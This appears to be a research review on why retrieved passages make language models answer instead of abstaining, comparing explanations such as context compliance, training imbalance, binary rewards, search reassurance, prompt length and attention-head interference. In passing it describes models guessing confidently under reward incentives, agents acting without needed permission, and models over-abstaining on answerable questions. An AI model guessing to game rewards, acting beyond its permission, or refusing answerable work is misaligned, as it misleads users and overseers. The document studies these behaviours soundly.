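Researchers have proposed several reasons why retrieved passages might make a model answer when it should abstain. The model may answer from whatever text it receives, its training may have taught it to answer, or searching may raise its confidence. Long prompts or interference inside the network may also contribute. The evidence best fits a narrower version of the first explanation, in which a model answers when a passage contains a plausible answer. No study seems to have tested the explanations against each other, and most of the relevant experiments have no closed-book condition.

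An explanation has to account for why retrieved text sometimes raises abstention and sometimes lowers it, not only for why models abstain too little in general. In the experiment by Ren and colleagues, off-topic passages raised abstention in all five models, while closely related passages without the answer lowered it in two models and raised it in two others. Joren and colleagues suggest that any contextual information may raise a model's confidence, but off-topic text is also contextual information, and it raised abstention.

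### Answering from the supplied text

Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, use the term "context compliance" for cases where retrieved text controls the answer even though it conflicts with what the model learned in training. Their example is whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. If the retrieved passage repeats the popular misconception that it does, a model that answers "yes" is faithful to the passage but wrong.

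*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) introduces the similar term "compliance bias" for something different, the incentive for AI agents to go ahead with a task when they lack the information or permission they need. An agent told to "give Sarah a bonus" might guess which Sarah and how much. The paper's argument concerns actions taken through software tools, such as payments and changes to records. Neither term was coined for cases where a passage simply lacks the answer.

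To measure context compliance, Chen, Qian and colleagues took 500 questions from TruthfulQA and gave the model the most common misconception about each as the only passage. With a standard RAG prompt, the model answered 15.0% correctly. They did not ask the same questions closed-book, so it is unclear how many the model would have got wrong anyway. Their scoring also did not separate refusals from wrong answers, so some of the other 85% may have been abstentions. If so, the false passages could even have made the model more cautious.

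Their larger test included a closed-book condition, in which Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 44.7% of 2,250 questions correctly without passages. It answered 84.9% correctly with the original passages and 63.0% with passages the researchers had altered to mislead it. Even the altered passages helped on balance, probably because many still contained other evidence for the right answer. Telling the model to override text that conflicted with established facts raised accuracy on the altered passages to 73.5%, so whether the model follows misleading text depends partly on its instructions.

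Context compliance could predict either more or less abstention when the passages lack the answer. A model that follows the text faithfully should report that the answer isn't there, and most models in *DeclineCraft* did this more often when given passages from the Minecraft wiki. Compliance predicts less abstention only if it means picking an answer from the text whenever something in it could serve as one.

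Several results support this narrower version:

- Setiawan's models answered far more often when one passage supported a wrong answer than when no passage contained an answer.
- In the medical test by Rayeed and colleagues, a page that named only the family of the correct disease produced less abstention than the same page without that sentence.
- In the multiple-choice test by Wang and colleagues, most of the new errors were the particular wrong option that the passage suggested.

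A candidate answer can lower abstention even if it doesn't come from a passage. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Gemma abstained much less often, and gpt-oss slightly less often, after a confident earlier statement in the assistant's voice.

The narrower version also explains why off-topic passages don't reduce abstention, since they rarely contain anything that fits the question. It is harder to check against the closely related passages used by Ren and colleagues, who did not record which ones contained a plausible wrong answer. Even if such answers led GPT-3 and ChatGPT to abstain less, that would not explain why GPT-4 and Llama 2 abstained more when given similar passages.

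### Training with few unanswerable examples

Instruction tuning turns a base model, which only continues text, into a chatbot by training it further on examples of instructions and good replies. If nearly all the examples with passages also have answers, the model may learn to answer whenever it is given a passage. If this explanation is right, instruction-tuned models should abstain less than their base versions, and adding examples with "I don't know" as the correct reply should make them abstain more.

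The imbalance in training examples can explain the effect of retrieval only if it is worse for examples with passages than for those without. Otherwise, training would lower abstention equally with and without retrieval. The makers of the leading models generally keep their training data private, so outsiders can't count the examples of each kind.

In *A Tale of Trust and Accuracy* (2024), Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned versions of four open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They gave each model up to ten Wikipedia passages and told it to reply "NO-RES" if none contained the answer. Contrary to the first prediction, the instruction-tuned versions generally rejected more questions than the base versions. For example, when given a single passage that lacked the answer, Llama 2's chat version rejected 30.2% of TriviaQA questions, while the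 base version seldom rejected any. Falcon was an exception, because its instruction-tuned version almost never rejected a question.

This counts against the simple claim that instruction tuning teaches models to answer everything. But the prompt told the models to reject such questions, and instruction tuning teaches models to follow instructions, so the higher rates may reflect instruction-following more than caution. The instruction also reduced accuracy: removing it raised the Llama 2 chat version's accuracy on TriviaQA with five passages from 46.1% to 55.1%, but the base version's only from 61.2% to 62.2%.

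Cuconasu and colleagues also ran the questions closed-book with "NO-RES" allowed, but they report only accuracy for those runs, so their results can't show whether instruction tuning changes how a model responds to the presence of passages.

Joren and colleagues tested the training explanation more directly by changing the training examples. They trained three versions of Mistral 7B on 2,000 questions with passages. They trained one only on correct answers. For the other two, they replaced 400 of the answers with "I don't know", at random for one version and only where the context was insufficient for the other. The table shows the results on 500 test questions from each dataset, all with passages.

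| Version of Mistral 7B | Musique: right | Musique: wrong | Musique: abstained | HotpotQA: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 28.8% | 59.4% | 11.8% | 9.2% |
| Answers only | 31.4% | 68.6% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% "I don't know", at random | 23.0% | 75.8% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| 20% "I don't know", insufficient context | 23.0% | 74.8% | 2.2% | 2.0% |

Training on answers alone eliminated abstention on both datasets. On Musique, one pass through the 2,000 examples was enough, even though the prompt still included an instruction to say "I don't know" if uncertain. This is good evidence that training without unanswerable examples can stop a model from abstaining.

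Both versions trained on some examples with "I don't know" replies abstained far less than the original model and gave more wrong answers, so the experiment does not support adding some of these examples as a sufficient fix. On Musique, choosing the examples by context instead of at random added only five abstentions.

The design may explain why the extra examples helped so little. With random replacements, the model had no way to learn when it should abstain. With targeted replacements, the examples were still inconsistent. About 55% of Musique's test questions had insufficient context. If the training questions were similar, about 1,100 had insufficient context, and the model learned to decline 400 of them but to answer the other 700. Joren and colleagues also found that results varied greatly between saved copies of the model, and they kept the copy with the most correct answers, which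 favours copies that guess.

Training with Trust-Align has worked better. In *DeclineCraft*, the model trained this way abstained on most unanswerable questions, but also on many answerable ones. The number of unanswerable training examples may therefore matter less than how clearly they show when to abstain.

The retrained versions of Mistral were not tested closed-book (without passages) either. The original model abstained less on Musique with passages than without them, but answers-only training might have eliminated abstention in both conditions, and with it the difference between them.

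### Rewards for answering

Kalai and colleagues find that models have an incentive to guess when scores are based only on right answers. The same incentive exists in reinforcement learning if the model earns a reward only for a right final answer.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian find similar incentives in tests of AI agents. GAIA, for example, grades only the final answer, so an agent gets no credit for checking its assumptions. They also cite research showing that graders of web agents give a zero both to an agent that abstains and to one that leaks a user's credit card details. But flawed scoring can also reward inaction. On the τ-bench benchmark, an agent that returned empty responses scored 38%, more than GPT-4o.

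Binary rewards alone can't explain why passages change abstention. They don't penalize wrong answers, so the threshold for answering is zero, and a model that had fully learned this incentive would answer every question with or without passages. Under Kalai and colleagues' rule, with a one-point penalty for wrong answers, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 50%. A passage that raised the model's estimate of its chances from 40% to 60% would then turn an abstention into an answer, but the penalty wouldn't explain why the passage raised the estimate.

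Changing the penalty for wrong answers during training can have a large effect. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) reports that on one logic puzzle, which involved no retrieved passages, wrong answers fell from 62.5% to 4.7% when the penalty rose from zero to one. These percentages would fit 40 and 3 wrong answers out of 64 attempts. However, the abstentions were not well targeted. The models gave much the same explanations for abstaining whether they had avoided an error or declined a problem that models trained with lower penalties often solved.

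Xuan and colleagues provide evidence from models that search. They started from Search-R1, a standard method that rewards an exactly correct final answer and the right output format, but not honest confidence. Adding their reward for honest confidence lowered calibration error on HotpotQA for all three models they tested. For example, the error fell from 0.424 to 0.326 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.408 to 0.269 for Qwen3-4B. Accuracy changed by no more than 2 percentage points.

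The exact form of the reward mattered. One version used this formula, where *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the stated confidence:

reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

An answer given with zero confidence earns zero whether it is right (1 − 1) or wrong (0 − 0), so a model that always states zero confidence gains nothing from being right. With this reward, the smallest model's calibration error on Natural Questions fell from 0.528 to 0.091, but its accuracy also fell, from 43.1% to 22.3%. The version of the reward that worked best gives every right answer at least one point and every wrong answer at most zero.

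These results show that rewards during search training can strongly affect stated confidence. They don't show that the standard reward lowers abstention, because the formulas have no separate outcome for abstaining. The researchers also didn't train a model with the same reward but without search, so the reward may cause overconfidence even without search.

Developers often train reasoning modes by rewarding correct final answers, which may encourage guessing. In *DeclineCraft*, turning on the thinking mode lowered closed-book abstention significantly in 8 of 13 models and raised it in none. With passages, the effect varied by model. If reward training encouraged guessing in these models, it did so most consistently without passages. However, most of the lost abstentions became claims that the item in the question did not exist, and the finding changes if such claims count as abstentions.

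### Searching as false reassurance

Xuan and colleagues suggest that search raises a model's confidence because, unlike running code, it rarely signals failure. They think the model then treats having searched as having checked enough, and mistakes words shared by the question and the passage for evidence.

This account contains two separate ideas. If searching itself raises the model's confidence, the same passages should raise it more when the model has searched for them than when a user has pasted them in. If the cause is words shared between the question and the passages, it shouldn't matter who did the search, and passages that repeat more of the question should reduce abstention even if they contain nothing that could pass for an answer.

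Xuan and colleagues did not test either idea, because their comparison of search with code changed both the tool and the subject of the questions.

*DeclineCraft* comes closer to testing the effect of repeated searching. In one condition, a model could trigger up to two more rounds of retrieval if it judged its passages insufficient. Average abstention on unanswerable questions fell from 56.4% with a single round to 46.4% in this condition, and the drop was significant in 30 of 40 configurations. Accuracy on answerable questions rose only slightly, from 68.5% to 69.3%.

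This fits the idea that extra searching makes a model more confident, but extra rounds also add text and may find passages that come closer to an answer. The models still abstained far more often than the closed-book average, so searching did not reduce abstention overall. In Xie and colleagues' study, abstention varied with the content of the retrieved documents, and several models abstained about as often with a search tool as without one. In those models, searching alone must therefore have little effect on confidence, or something else must offset it.

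Shared words do not seem to be enough to lower abstention either. In the study by Rayeed and colleagues, pages about the right drug raised abstention if they named neither the disease nor its family, even though they shared the question's most important word, such as "lovastatin". Similarly, the wiki's passages about horse armour share many words with the question about copper horse armour.

This cause is also hard to identify from individual mistakes. In an example from Cuconasu and colleagues, Falcon 7B-Instruct had to name the film that won the Oscar for best picture in 1976. One passage called *Network* one of the year's great critical successes, then said that *Rocky* won best picture. The model answered "Network". Matching "1976" in the question might explain this answer, but the sentence about *Rocky* shares the more important words "won" and "best picture". *Network* also appeared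 in a second passage, so repetition is another possible cause.

### The amount of text

Cuconasu and colleagues suggest two ways that more passages could reduce abstention. Additional passages are more likely to include a tempting wrong answer, and they lengthen the prompt, which may weaken an instruction to abstain. The most striking drop was for Llama 3 8B-Instruct on Natural Questions, where the rejection rate fell from 45.16% with five passages to 13.46% with eight.

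The two rates cover different questions, because the test drops a question once one of its passages contains the answer. The study's retrieval figures imply that the model rejected 635 of 1,406 questions with five passages and 164 of 1,218 with eight. The sixth to eighth passages therefore supplied an answer to 188 questions. Even if the model had rejected all 188 with five passages, it would also have rejected 447 of the remaining 1,218, or 36.7%. Dropping the 188 questions can therefore explain at most 8.5 points of the 31.7-point fall.

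The prompt format is a more serious problem. Chat models are trained with a template, a set of markers that separates instructions from the user's text, but this result comes from a run without it. Without the template, the model generated random text when it had fewer than four passages, and its accuracy was still rising quickly between five and eight passages, from 22.6% to 28.8%. With the template, its rejection rate averaged 34%, and Cuconasu and colleagues mention no similar fall. The result may therefore reflect a model recovering from an unfamiliar prompt format more than its behavior in normal use.

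Other evidence also suggests that volume matters for some models. Llama 2 and Mistral rejected fewer questions as the number of passages grew, and most of the models in *ClinTraceBench* abstained less when given a patient's full record than when given only the last visit. In the study by Wu and colleagues, extra off-topic passages made the Llama models worse at following an instruction to abstain but hardly affected the Qwen models. Off-topic passages add length but few tempting answers, so this suggests that length alone can make some models less likely to follow the instruction.

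Prompt length can't explain the difference in abstention between prompts with passages and prompts without them. Ren and colleagues added ten off-topic passages, which made the prompt much longer, and abstention rose. At most, length may explain why abstention falls as a system adds more passages to a prompt that already has some.

### Signals inside the network

In 2025, Anthropic reported that one of its Claude models had an internal signal that favoured declining questions by default, and that familiar names suppressed this signal. If a name was familiar but the model lacked the fact needed to answer, it could invent an answer. Retrieved passages might have a similar effect by making an unfamiliar subject look familiar, but the reported experiments did not test abstention with retrieved passages.

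*The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) examines how irrelevant text interferes with a model's recall of facts. It measures the score that a model gives each possible next word before converting the scores into probabilities. For the prompt "The capital of Germany is", adding the irrelevant sentence "Computers are useful" lowered the score for "Berlin" by 1.1, and a longer sentence about computers lowered it by 2.3. A false statement that the capital is Munich lowered it by 2.6, only slightly more than the longer sentence did. If the other scores stayed the same, a fall of 2.3 would cut the odds of "Berlin" to about a tenth of what they were.

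They traced part of the loss to a small number of attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. When the prompt contained irrelevant text, some of these heads shifted attention away from the question and gave less support to the right answer. The irrelevant words did not directly count against the answer.

Kukreja and colleagues then blocked about ten of these heads, roughly 1% of the total, from attending to the context. On average, this recovered 57% of the accuracy the models had lost to irrelevant text on four tasks. Blocking about twenty heads recovered only 30.5%, perhaps because some of the additional heads also help the model use relevant text.

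This mechanism could explain why irrelevant passages make models abandon right answers, as happened with Qwen in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* It doesn't predict whether a model with less support for the right answer will abstain or give a wrong one. The study of this mechanism tested base models and measured accuracy, not abstention. Its tests with documents always included the supporting passages, so the context was never insufficient.

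### An experiment to separate the explanations

The explanations make different predictions about which change to a prompt or to a model's training will lower abstention.

| Explanation | Change that should lower abstention |
|---|---|
| Answering from the supplied text | Adding a plausible but unsupported answer to a passage |
| Shared words | Rewording a passage to repeat more of the question |
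| Reassurance from searching | Presenting the same passages as the result of the model's own search |
| Amount of text | Adding off-topic text |
| Few unanswerable training examples | Removing "I don't know" examples that include passages from training |
| Rewards for answering | Removing the penalty for wrong answers in training |

A tester could check the first four explanations with one experiment. Each question would come with insufficient passages that vary in four ways: with or without a plausible answer, with many or few words from the question, from the model's own search or from the user, and short or long. That makes 16 versions of each question, plus a closed-book version, so 200 questions would need 3,400 replies. To measure the effect of one feature, the tester would compare the eight versions that have it with the eight that don't, since the other three features would be equally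 common in both groups.

For the room 404 question, the passages could explain what a 404 error means and mention in passing that Bell Labs did early work on computer networks. This would suggest a laboratory as the answer without supporting it. In the matching version, the same sentence would mention an American university instead. To vary the source of the passages, the tester would either return the fixed passages as results for the model's own search query or paste the same text into the user's message.

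If the mention of Bell Labs lowers abstention and the other three changes have little effect, the model is answering with whatever candidate the text offers. If abstention falls only when the passages appear as search results, reassurance is the better explanation. The features may also work together. For example, a long prompt might matter only when it contains a plausible answer, and comparing the 16 versions would show this.

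Testing the two training explanations requires retraining. A researcher could train four copies of one base model on the same questions, varying when "I don't know" is the correct reply to unanswerable ones: never, only without passages, only with insufficient passages, or in both cases. If the fault comes from a lack of training examples that show abstention with passages, then adding passages should reduce abstention most in the copy that learned to abstain only without them. The copy that learned to abstain only with passages should abstain more when they are added.

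To test the effect of rewards, the researcher could train four more copies by reinforcement learning, with or without a search tool and with or without a penalty for wrong answers. If binary rewards encourage guessing on their own, both copies trained without a penalty should abstain less in every condition. If the problem comes from combining these rewards with search, the copy trained with search and no penalty should abstain less mainly when it has passages to read. All eight copies should take the same closed-book test, and the researcher should not choose which saved version of a copy to keep based only on its number of right answers.
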